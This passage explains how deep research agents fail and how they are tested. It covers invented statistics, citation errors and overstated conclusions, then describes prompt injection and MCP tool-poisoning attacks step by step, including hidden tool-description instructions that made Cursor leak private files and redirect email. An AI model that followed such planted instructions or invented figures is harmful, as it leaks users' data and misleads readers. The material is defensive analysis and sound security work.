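The three systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors in final reports involved citations and 30% were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the identifiers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of final errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic that the orchestrator had invented and attached to a real source. TrajectoryKit runs a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, while the other two use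 much stronger models for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that the model matters more than the arrangement of agents, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

#### How 70.8% and 84.7% can both be right

AI-Q's researchers made far more errors than its orchestrator, but the orchestrator accounted for most of the errors in the final reports. In the researchers' notes, 70.8% of sampled sentences failed the test. Of the about 236 errors in the final reports, the test traced 200 (84.7%) to the orchestrator.

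Of the sentences that needed a citation, 41.3% lacked adequate support. Orchestrator errors affected roughly 35% of all sentences that needed one, and researcher errors affected about 6%. The 35% estimate is close to the orchestrator's own error rate of 30.9%.

The researchers' errors fall from 70.8% to about 6% partly because the orchestrator doesn't use every note, and partly because the tracing method works backward from the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a price and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the fault is attributed only to the orchestrator. Adding the citation would expose the researcher's error, so a perfect orchestrator would remove fewer than 84.7% of the faults.

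Some invented claims also become harder to spot on the way to the report. In one AI-Q run, a researcher agent wrote a note with a made-up procedure for scheduling cloud computers, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator turned this into a vaguer sentence and kept the citation. The orchestrator passed its own test because it had summarized the note correctly.

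#### How far to trust the test

Two people labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The automated test chose the same label 76% of the time. At that rate, the gap between 3.8% and 70.8% is still convincing, but small differences between agents are not. The test also covers only English text and leaves out tables, which may contain many of a research report's numbers.

Commercial products have similar problems. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the visible research steps of five commercial systems and one open-source system. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in the evidence the researchers could recover. Another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source even though the agent had retrieved a suitable one. The researchers chose 100 tasks that tend to produce such errors, so the rates in everyday use are probably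 lower.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A report can cite each finding correctly and still state its conclusion more firmly or broadly than the sources together justify, which is called claim smoothing. Hirsch's test can miss this because it checks for passages that support a sentence but not for passages that limit it.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured this problem directly in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. One of their questions was whether image tokens or Stable Diffusion was the more promising way to train models on both text and images. A model that uses image tokens turns a picture into a series of codes and predicts them one by one, much as a language model predicts words. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a picture.

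GPT-5.6 Luna's report concluded that image tokens appeared more promising as a route to a single general-purpose model. The test handled this conclusion in five steps:

1. **Extract the conclusion.** A language model picked out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and kept any hedges and limits.
2. **Look for evidence on both sides.** A support agent searched every document the report cited for evidence in favor. It found that Emu3, which uses image tokens, had beaten SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, when people judged the results. A skeptic agent searched the same documents for evidence that contradicted or limited the conclusion. It found that Emu3 had scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automated test of image generation.
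3. **Identify the aspects.** The software listed the issues that the documents raised, such as performance and how well each approach fits the way language models learn.
4. **Group the evidence.** It put both Emu3 results under performance, so that the judge could compare them directly.
5. **Score the conclusion.** GPT-5 decided how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence.

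| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or level of certainty |
| 4 | Substantially narrow or rebalance the conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Luna's conclusion scored 4. A faithful report would have called the evidence mixed. The documents showed that image tokens were workable and improving fast, but several studies found that diffusion or mixed models scaled better and needed less computing power.

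The question asked for a winner, which may have encouraged the mistake. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing in comparisons like this one and in broad overviews. Agents also combined separate findings into claims that nobody had tested. For example, one report described three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run, then said they would work together at very large scale.

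#### Seven systems

The researchers tested seven systems on up to 125 questions from four sets. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across the sets. The last column covers ResearcherBench, the largest set.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 19% |
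| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | Under 1% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Unknown |

The number of documents cited probably doesn't explain much of Gemini's result. Gemini cited an average of 39 per ResearcherBench report, compared with about 9 for Luna, which gave the skeptic agent more places to find objections. But among reports by the same system, those with more sources had barely more smoothing.

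The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages. Two authors scored 73 conclusions themselves and gave the same score to 58% of them. GPT-5 matched one author's score on 56% and came within one point on 93%. However, that author gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. It gave Luna an average of 1.71 and Gemini 3.04, while the author gave them 1.96 and 2.71. Judges from Google and Anthropic gave all three systems in this sample lower scores but ranked them in the same order.

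#### Reading the cited pages

Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. It relied mainly on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, so it would have missed any qualification further down an unopened page.

The share of pages opened is a poor measure of reading. QUEST opened the most pages, but another model read them and passed on only extracts related to QUEST's stated goal. The Claude figures count only full-page fetches, because Anthropic encrypts its search results.

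To test the effect of reading more directly, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports from the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with web search turned off. In some runs, they also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid combining findings into stronger claims. These are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or more on 61 ResearcherBench questions:

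| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the documents and instructions cut the share by more than half for both models. The instructions were to look for limits, which the models could find in the full text. The improved reports were longer than the originals and often kept the same main point but added its conditions.

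An agent may have the right passage and not use it. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, agents tended to use what they found early and neglect later material. They also preferred evidence that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An exception that appears on only one page is therefore especially easy to lose.

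### Repairing the pipeline

#### Fewer handovers

The theoretical case for using one agent is simple. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context window, and *M* the messages that several agents would make from it. Because *M* comes from *C*, it can't contain more information about the answer:

```text
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

Here, *I* is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this argument on questions that require several facts, giving one agent and several multi-agent designs the same total number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best multi-agent design 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the multi-agent designs mostly did better, but the models barely reasoned at all.

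The argument depends on a single agent using its whole context equally well, which often doesn't happen in long research tasks. *PACE* (2026) adds that several agents can do better when a task needs separate contexts or outside tools working in parallel. Tran and Kiela's questions also have short answers, so their results don't show that a single agent would write a better-supported report.

Information can also be lost when one agent delegates work to another. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that gave coding work to another agent. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a required detail but failed to pass it on in time.

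The most informative experiment suggests that the number of agents matters less than how they write their notes. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds, or eight agents played one round each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. These are the average scores, out of 5, for GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four rounds of the ten games where handovers did the most damage:

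| What each player had | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own memory of every round | 4.24 |
| The full record of other agents' rounds | 4.29 |
| A short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A short note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |

Changing agents did no harm when the new one received the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Asking for a more structured note didn't help much, because the writer had already lost the observations it needed. The tests used artificial games, so the loss may be larger or smaller in web research. But the same danger exists when an orchestrator repeatedly updates a summary of battery prices. An odd figure in one source may make sense only after a later search, and by then the summary may have dropped it.

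#### Raw passages in place of notes

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q, each on its own. In one, the orchestrator received snippets from the pages that the researchers had cited instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, it kept the notes but had an extra instruction not to use information without citations. They tested both on all 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench:

| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality, out of 100 |
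|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without making the reports noticeably worse. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so the exact gain is uncertain. Snippets have a slight advantage because they raised precision more. No experiment combined the two changes.

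The instruction also reduced uncited sentences from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation problems must have made up a larger share than before. The orchestrator may have been adding citations that covered only part of a sentence. *SearchSwarm* (2026) guards against this by telling its agents that an invalid citation is worse than none, and that they should drop or flag a claim they can't support.

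Raw text can be too long to pass on in full. The documents behind a Sonnet 5 report came to about 324,000 tokens, more than some context windows can hold. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that even a complete message can be hard for a model to use. A sensible compromise is to keep both the exact words and a short summary. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each quotation with its address and a summary, and no model rewrites these records before the writing stage. The system scored better than its rivals on report quality, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the quotations.

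#### A separate checker

A verifier can compare a claim with its evidence before the claim reaches the report. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), the verifier checks whether the cited passages support an answer and rule out plausible alternatives. If not, it sends the answer back with an explanation of what is missing. The verifier in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) combines this kind of judgment with a fixed rule that every cited URL must match a page the system opened.

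Checking early makes sense because later steps can build on a mistake. In Zhan and colleagues' study, more than 57% of the errors that led to others in Gemini's and OpenAI's systems occurred in the first third of the research. But such chains were uncommon, with fewer than 2% of planned actions in any system resting on an earlier false claim.

The best evidence for a checker comes from the smoothing study, in which Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using evidence collected by the support and skeptic agents. Scores on an expert-written checklist rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Revision with the full documents added 4.1 and 9.7 points, while revision without extra material added only 0.4 and 1.1. For Luna, the collected evidence was about 11,000 tokens long, compared with 117,000 for the full documents. But the revised reports were two to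 three times as long as the originals, which gave them more chances to meet the checklist, and the researchers didn't measure whether revision reduced smoothing.

A checker also makes mistakes, and its corrections can introduce new ones. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found deep research agents unreliable at revising reports over several rounds. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds of editing. So if a checker finds one unsupported battery price, the system should send the writer only the sentence containing it and the relevant passages, and keep the rest of the report unchanged.

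## False pages, hidden instructions and unsafe servers

A checker that compares claims with their sources can't tell whether the sources are honest. If a fake market report gives a false battery price, an agent can quote it correctly, link to it and pass every citation test described so far. Harmful content can reach an agent at three points:

| Where it enters | What is wrong | What could happen |
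|---|---|---|
| A web page | It states something false | The report repeats a wrong price |
| A web page or tool description | It contains instructions for the model | The agent leaves out a competitor's prices or sends private files to a stranger |
| An MCP server | It is malicious or badly written | An attacker reads the agent's queries or runs programs on the user's computer |

### Pages that state falsehoods

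Chatbots with web search often repeat false news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that 10 leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). For each of 10 false claims, the testers asked a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a question that tried to get around the chatbot's safety rules (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025).

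This design gives only 30 answers per chatbot. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, a difference of two answers.

Part of the increase probably came from chatbots answering more questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had reduced refusals and added web access since the previous audit. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but gave them more chances to spread falsehoods. Perplexity debunked every claim in 2024 and repeated almost half in 2025.

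In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, down from 35% in an earlier audit, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each audit uses claims in the news at the time, so the drop is weak evidence that the chatbots improved.

#### Chatbots compared with search results

People who don't use a chatbot may find the same false pages through a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

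The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines. This was despite a lenient standard for search engines, under which a page of results passed unless every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A person could still click a link that repeated the falsehood on a page that passed. The AI summaries above some search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most.

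One question was about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI credited the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't warn until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

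The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them. Claude's failed answers cited such media more often than its successful ones, perhaps because the sources misled Claude or because the harder questions had fewer reliable sources. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which NPR cites, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

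Google objected that the questions were rare and didn't represent normal use, which is a fair reason not to treat the results as an everyday error rate. But people often give research agents specialized questions that few reliable pages cover, so the results may be more relevant to these agents than to ordinary chatbot use.

The language of the search may matter too. NPR used only English, but it also describes a study in *Nature* that found models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

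#### Many copies of one claim

Propagandists, including at least one pro-Kremlin site, now use AI to publish more articles. AI also makes it easier to publish the same falsehood under many names. Zhan and colleagues found that agents prefer evidence repeated in many passages, so 20 copies of a false story could outweigh one correction.

An agent should therefore count the independent sources for a claim, not the pages that repeat it. If 20 articles about battery prices rely on the same press release, they count as one source. The agent can look for the earliest version or the original data, but this is difficult when the copies don't name their source.

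Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. This is his experience, not a measured result, but a developer could easily add this step to an agent and test it.

#### Reliable news, badly reported

A larger study shows that assistants also make mistakes with good sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries review 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025.

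The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems affected 31%, factual errors or altered quotations 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so the 45% doesn't measure how often false pages mislead the assistants. In one answer, Gemini failed to recognize a radio segment as satire, used it as evidence in answering a serious question about Elon Musk, and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

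The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the share of its answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the next. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, although the answers behind it were more than a year old.

### Hidden instructions

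Prompt injection works because a language model receives commands and data in one stream. The host puts the developer's instructions, the user's question, the tool definitions and the text of web pages into the same context window. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give web pages less authority. But the model processes all of it as tokens and can still treat a sentence on a page as an instruction.

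Databases once had a similar problem. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no equally firm boundary, because it has to interpret a page's text to use it.

An injected instruction can also pass from one agent to another. If a reader agent copies it into a summary, the orchestrator receives it from part of its own system. The NSA warns about such chains and recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even output from a component that has passed a security review.

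#### When an agent can leak data

An injection is most dangerous when an agent has private data, reads untrusted pages and can send information out. An agent without private data has little to leak, and an attacker has no easy way to give instructions to an agent that reads no untrusted content. If the agent can't send information out, it can't leak the data it has.

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
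|---|---|---|---|
| Searches only the public web | Only what the user typed | Yes | Yes |
| Searches only a company's files | Yes | Some, such as emails from outside | No, if it has no other tools |
| Searches both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column may be surprising for agents that can only read. To open a page, an agent sends the page's address to a website, and that address can contain other information. An agent with access to a company's supplier contracts could therefore reveal a contract price to a website's owner without sending an email or changing a file. Search queries can also reveal information, although they go to the search company and not directly to an attacker.

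The NSA describes a case that met all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could receive broad access to a user's private and public code repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private material and publish it in a public repository without the user noticing. Restricting access to a single repository would have limited the damage.

#### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The model reads the description before it calls any tool, but the user may see only the tool's name. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the attack and demonstrated it in Cursor, a programming assistant.

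The researchers first connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. Instructions hidden in the tool's description told the model to read private files and send their contents along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but didn't show everything it would send, so the user could approve it without seeing the stolen data.

In another test, Cursor was connected to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description contained false rules about how to send email, and Cursor sent all messages to the attacker instead of to the person the user had named. The model only had to read the description for the attack to work; it didn't have to call the malicious server's tool. A research agent could be vulnerable in the same way if an unnecessary server's tool description included instructions for using the agent's search tool.

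A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. In a demonstration described by the NSA, a malicious server presented a harmless tool, then switched to harmful instructions after the tool's second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server.

These experiments show that the attacks worked on real software, but not how often they succeed or whether they would work against current models.

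Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full descriptions and checking that they haven't changed. A host can do the second part by storing a fingerprint of each definition when the user approves it:

```python
import hashlib
import json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def tools_to_review(tools, approved):
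    return [
        tool["name"] for tool in tools
        if approved.get(tool["name"]) != fingerprint(tool)
    ]
```

Whenever the host fetches the tool list, it compares the new fingerprints with the approved ones and withholds any new or changed tool until someone reviews it. This would catch the switch in the WhatsApp case, but not a description that was malicious from the start or an instruction in a search result. Even a spelling correction would trigger a review, which could become tiresome with hundreds of tools.

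### Unsafe servers

Some dangers, such as ordinary programming errors in MCP servers, don't depend on fooling the model. Willison distinguishes these errors, which developers can easily fix, from the more insidious problem of misleading tool descriptions, though the same server can have both.

#### The flaw in mcp-remote

One of the most serious errors was in mcp-remote, a program that lets applications built for local MCP servers connect to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that a malicious server could return a specially written web address while the user was signing in. This address caused the user's computer to run the attacker's commands, even if the agent never searched for anything or read a page.

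The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. An attacker could run any command on Windows, but the researchers demonstrated more limited control on macOS and Linux. Someone on the same local network could also exploit the flaw by intercepting an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record listed no known exploitation on July 9, 2025, the day of disclosure. The case still shows why a developer should check the software that connects an agent to a server as well as the server itself. Many applications can now connect to remote servers without mcp-remote, but their own sign-in code still needs checking.

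#### How common server flaws are

Collections of known flaws show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 24 confirmed vulnerabilities and found that 14 had the highest severity rating. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from public vulnerability records and reports on GitHub. Researchers are more likely to report serious flaws than minor ones, so neither collection represents the average server.

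Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers instead. An automated tool sent test requests to 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026. These are some of the problems it flagged:

| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No OAuth sign-in | 380 |
| Signs of tool poisoning | 47 |
| Could pass user input to system commands | 38 |
| Could make requests to private network addresses | 29 |
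| Prompt injection | 22 |

The 380 servers without OAuth make up 91.8% of the total, but many may have used an account key instead. In one scan of 464 servers, Padilla found that 106 (23%) offered tools without requiring any credentials.

The other figures are also uncertain. Excluding sign-in problems, the full results list 275 problems, counting each server once for every kind of problem it had. Padilla filed reports on only 68 vulnerabilities, so many of the 275 may have been minor or mistaken. The scan for tool poisoning, for example, relied partly on finding suspicious phrases.

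Two of the confirmed cases involved tools that a research agent might use. One server passed search queries to its database without checking them, so a specially written query could change the database command. Its developer has released a fix.

Another server had a tool for fetching web pages that accepted any address, including private ones inside its cloud provider's network. Requests to some of these addresses can return access keys. A test request took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. Padilla treats this difference as proof that the server could reach the private service. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained a key.

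The developer fixed the tool by allowing it to open only approved websites. A general research agent can't work this way, because nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. Its page reader should accept public addresses, refuse private ones, and repeat the check at every redirect.

#### Signing in

Early versions of MCP left sign-in almost entirely to developers, because most servers ran on the user's own computer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace how the rules changed:

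| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No mandatory sign-in rules for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 became the standard for signing in over HTTP |
| June 2025 | Servers had to check that an access token was meant for them |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves with a published document |

The March rules also require a protection called PKCE. The client creates a one-time secret and starts the sign-in by sending only a value calculated from it. It must then send the secret itself to finish signing in, so someone who intercepts the code issued between these two steps can't use it. The June rule prevents a server from accepting a token that another service's sign-in system issued for a different purpose.

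Before November, new clients usually registered with a sign-in service through dynamic client registration, which lets any application register automatically. This suits a protocol meant to connect programs whose developers have never met. But an attacker can also register an application, so the service has to check carefully where it sends the user after sign-in.

Sign-in is still optional. The NSA also notes that the protocol doesn't set mandatory rules for how long tokens last or how to cancel them. An attacker who steals a token that never expires can keep using it until someone notices. The July 2026 revision tightened the sign-in rules again, but the measurements here were taken before its release.

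Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% had no sign-in, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or account key. A public search tool may not need a sign-in, and most of the open servers the researchers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records its owner meant to keep internal.

The researchers then tested 119 servers with OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Dynamic client registration, which lets any client register, was a source of flaws in 96.6% of the servers. The sample covered only 5% of servers with OAuth, and the researchers had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which may be safer. The results are a serious warning about dynamic client registration, but they don't show that every OAuth server has a flaw.

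A local server avoids some of these problems, and the NSA recommends one for private data. The choice is less clear for web search, because the queries still go to an outside search company and the server runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Unless the host isolates it, a malicious local server could read files that a remote server could not reach.

### Two approaches to defense

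Developers disagree about how much to rely on the model's judgment. Some train models to ignore instructions in outside text and filter pages before the model reads them. Others assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the agent can do afterward. The NSA recommends both filters and limits but gives no measurements of how well either works.

#### Training and filtering

With training, the agent can keep all its tools and work without interruptions. Training is also the only approach here that helps with false statements. The chatbots in NPR's test often worked out from other sources that a magazine had never published a given story, which permission settings cannot detect.

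Even a model that rarely follows malicious instructions is vulnerable, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model follows a malicious instruction 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 malicious pages succeeds is about 40%. An attacker can also rewrite the instruction until it works on a public model and then publish that version. A test with fixed attacks may therefore understate the risk.

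Filters also miss some malicious pages, and they wrongly block some harmless ones. If an agent opens 10,000 pages and 10 are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of malicious pages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop about 10 malicious pages and 100 harmless ones. Some of the blocked harmless pages would probably be articles that quote examples of prompt injection, so an agent researching computer security would lose some of its best sources.

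Filtering also takes time and money. If another model checks 30 pages of 5,000 tokens each, it reads 150,000 extra tokens. A small model costs less but may miss subtle instructions. The NSA describes security filters made for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

#### Limiting what the agent can do

Limits on what an agent can do can work even when the model is fooled. An agent with no email tool can't send an email, whatever instructions it reads. The NSA recommends separating tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, giving each program only the access it needs, and running tools in a sandbox. It also recommends filtering outgoing connections to allow only specified addresses.

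These limits make the agent less useful. A strict list of allowed addresses would stop a research agent from opening most of the pages it finds. Asking the user to approve every new website would be safer than allowing all of them, but a report may need dozens, and people soon start approving requests without reading them. Invariant Labs' first Cursor test shows that approval also helps little if the user can't see what the agent is sending.

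For a company that wants to compare its own battery contracts with market prices, a better solution is to divide the work:

1. An agent with web access but no company files researches market prices and writes a report with sources.
2. The software passes the report to another agent, which can read the contracts but has no web access or other way to send data out.
3. That agent compares the prices and shows the result only to the user, as plain text without images or links that load automatically.

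The report could still contain a malicious instruction that distorts the comparison, but neither agent could send the contract prices to an attacker. However, the agent with the contracts can't look up a missing price. It has to ask the user for another search, and the user should check that the new query doesn't reveal anything confidential.

#### An agent that only reads the web

An agent that searches only public pages needs fewer protections. Its developer can leave out tools that send messages, run commands or change data, and keep account keys outside the context window. The host can also restrict page fetches to addresses the search tool returned, using the same list that helps it catch invented citations. This prevents the model from adding private information to an address, but the agent then can't follow links on a page unless the software adds them to the list.

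The search service still sees the queries, which could reveal, for example, that a company plans to buy a competitor. The user can leave out names and figures that the agent doesn't need, and the company can choose a search provider with acceptable rules on storing queries.

With these limits in place, the main remaining danger is a misleading report. A page could contain an instruction to recommend a certain battery maker, and the agent could follow it just by writing the report. Limits on tools don't prevent this, so the developer has to rely on training, filters and source checks. The developer can test these defenses by adding a harmless instruction, such as a request to mention a made-up company, to a page in a saved set of search results and comparing the reports written with and without it.

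## How research agents are tested

Most tests of research agents are either short-answer tests, in which the agent must give one fact that is hard to find but easy to check, or report tests, in which it writes a long text that could take many acceptable forms.

### Questions with one short answer

The best-known short-answer test is BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), its creators confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research couldn't solve the questions. An invented question in the same style might be:

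> A paper on battery cathodes appeared between 2008 and 2012 and has four authors. One later founded a company that went bankrupt within six years. Another earned an undergraduate degree from a university founded in the 1960s. What is the paper's title?

Someone who has the title can check these facts in a few minutes, but finding the paper without it may require looking through hundreds of others, because no single clue narrows the search much.

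An LLM judge compares the agent's answer with the correct one and marks it right or wrong. In early 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone and 86.6% for several agents working together.

Running all 1,266 questions is expensive, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses a subset of 120. Developers can use 60 of them to improve an agent and keep the other 60 for the final test, so that they don't tune the agent to the test questions. But with only 60 test questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

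*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) offers a compromise between testing agents on short answers and testing them on reports. Each of its 100 tasks requires a list of claims, such as all the research papers that use a given set of datasets. The test scores only the claims, not the prose around them.

### The live web or saved pages

BrowseComp lets agents search the live web. *CAFE* (2026) points out that this is realistic but makes results hard to reproduce. If an agent scores three points higher in June than in March, either the agent or the search service may have improved.

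*BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the web with about 100,000 saved pages and keeps 830 of BrowseComp's questions. The collection includes pages that people have confirmed as evidence for the answers, and others that look relevant but don't help. Testers can therefore also measure evidence recall, the share of the known relevant pages that an agent finds. They can't do this on the live web, where nobody has a complete list of relevant pages. Low recall suggests that the search failed, while a wrong answer despite high recall suggests that the model misused what it found.

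A saved collection also lets testers change one part of a system at a time. In their November 2026 comparison of CORE with two other research programs, Vuong and colleagues used two models besides GPT-5.4. These are the shares of correct answers on *BrowseComp-Plus*:

| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 80.7% | 87.1% |
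| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.7% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

A model's score varied by 9 to 14 points depending on the program, and a program's score varied by 12 to 19 points depending on the model. A score reported only as GPT-5.4's could therefore be 85% or 95%. All three programs searched the same index, so the results separate the model's effect from the program's. To measure a search service's effect, testers have to use the same model and program with each service, as Artificial Analysis did on the live web.

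How well one part works can also depend on the others. On a much larger collection of 553 million documents, Qwen answered more questions correctly with Tongyi DeepResearch than with OpenResearcher, while the other two models answered more correctly with OpenResearcher. The difference for Qwen was only six questions out of 57, but it gives developers a reason to test the combination they plan to use.

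That larger collection is more realistic because its creators built it independently of the questions. They kept only the 57 questions for which the collection supported every step toward the answer. With so few questions, GPT-5.4's score of 68.4% with CORE has a margin of error of about 12 points. The model's low evidence recall, 20.4%, is less of a concern than it seems because many documents repeat the same fact and an agent needs only one of them.

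Tests on saved pages work well for comparing versions of an agent, but they don't include paywalls, rate limits or news published after the pages were saved. A developer also needs a live test before release to find out whether the agent can reach its sources.

### DeepResearch Bench

*DeepResearch Bench* is a widely used test of research reports with 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. To set the mix of subjects, *DeepResearch Bench* started with 96,147 requests to a chatbot with web search and used a language model to pick out the 44,019 that needed deep research. It sorted these into 22 subjects and had experts write tasks in the same proportions. The test grades the quality of a report and its citations separately.

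#### RACE: the quality of the report

RACE uses an LLM judge to compare each report with a reference report on the same task:

1. The judge sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. For a task on whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, one example gives depth a weight of 0.35 and comprehensiveness 0.30.
2. It writes detailed criteria for each of these qualities.
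3. It scores both reports on every criterion and calculates a weighted total for each.
4. The software turns the two totals into a final score:

```text
score = 100 × report / (report + reference)
```

A report as good as the reference scores 50. If the reference earns 8 points out of 10, a report that earns 6 points scores 42.9, and a perfect report scores only 55.6. Small differences in the final score can therefore reflect larger differences in quality.

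#### FACT: the citations

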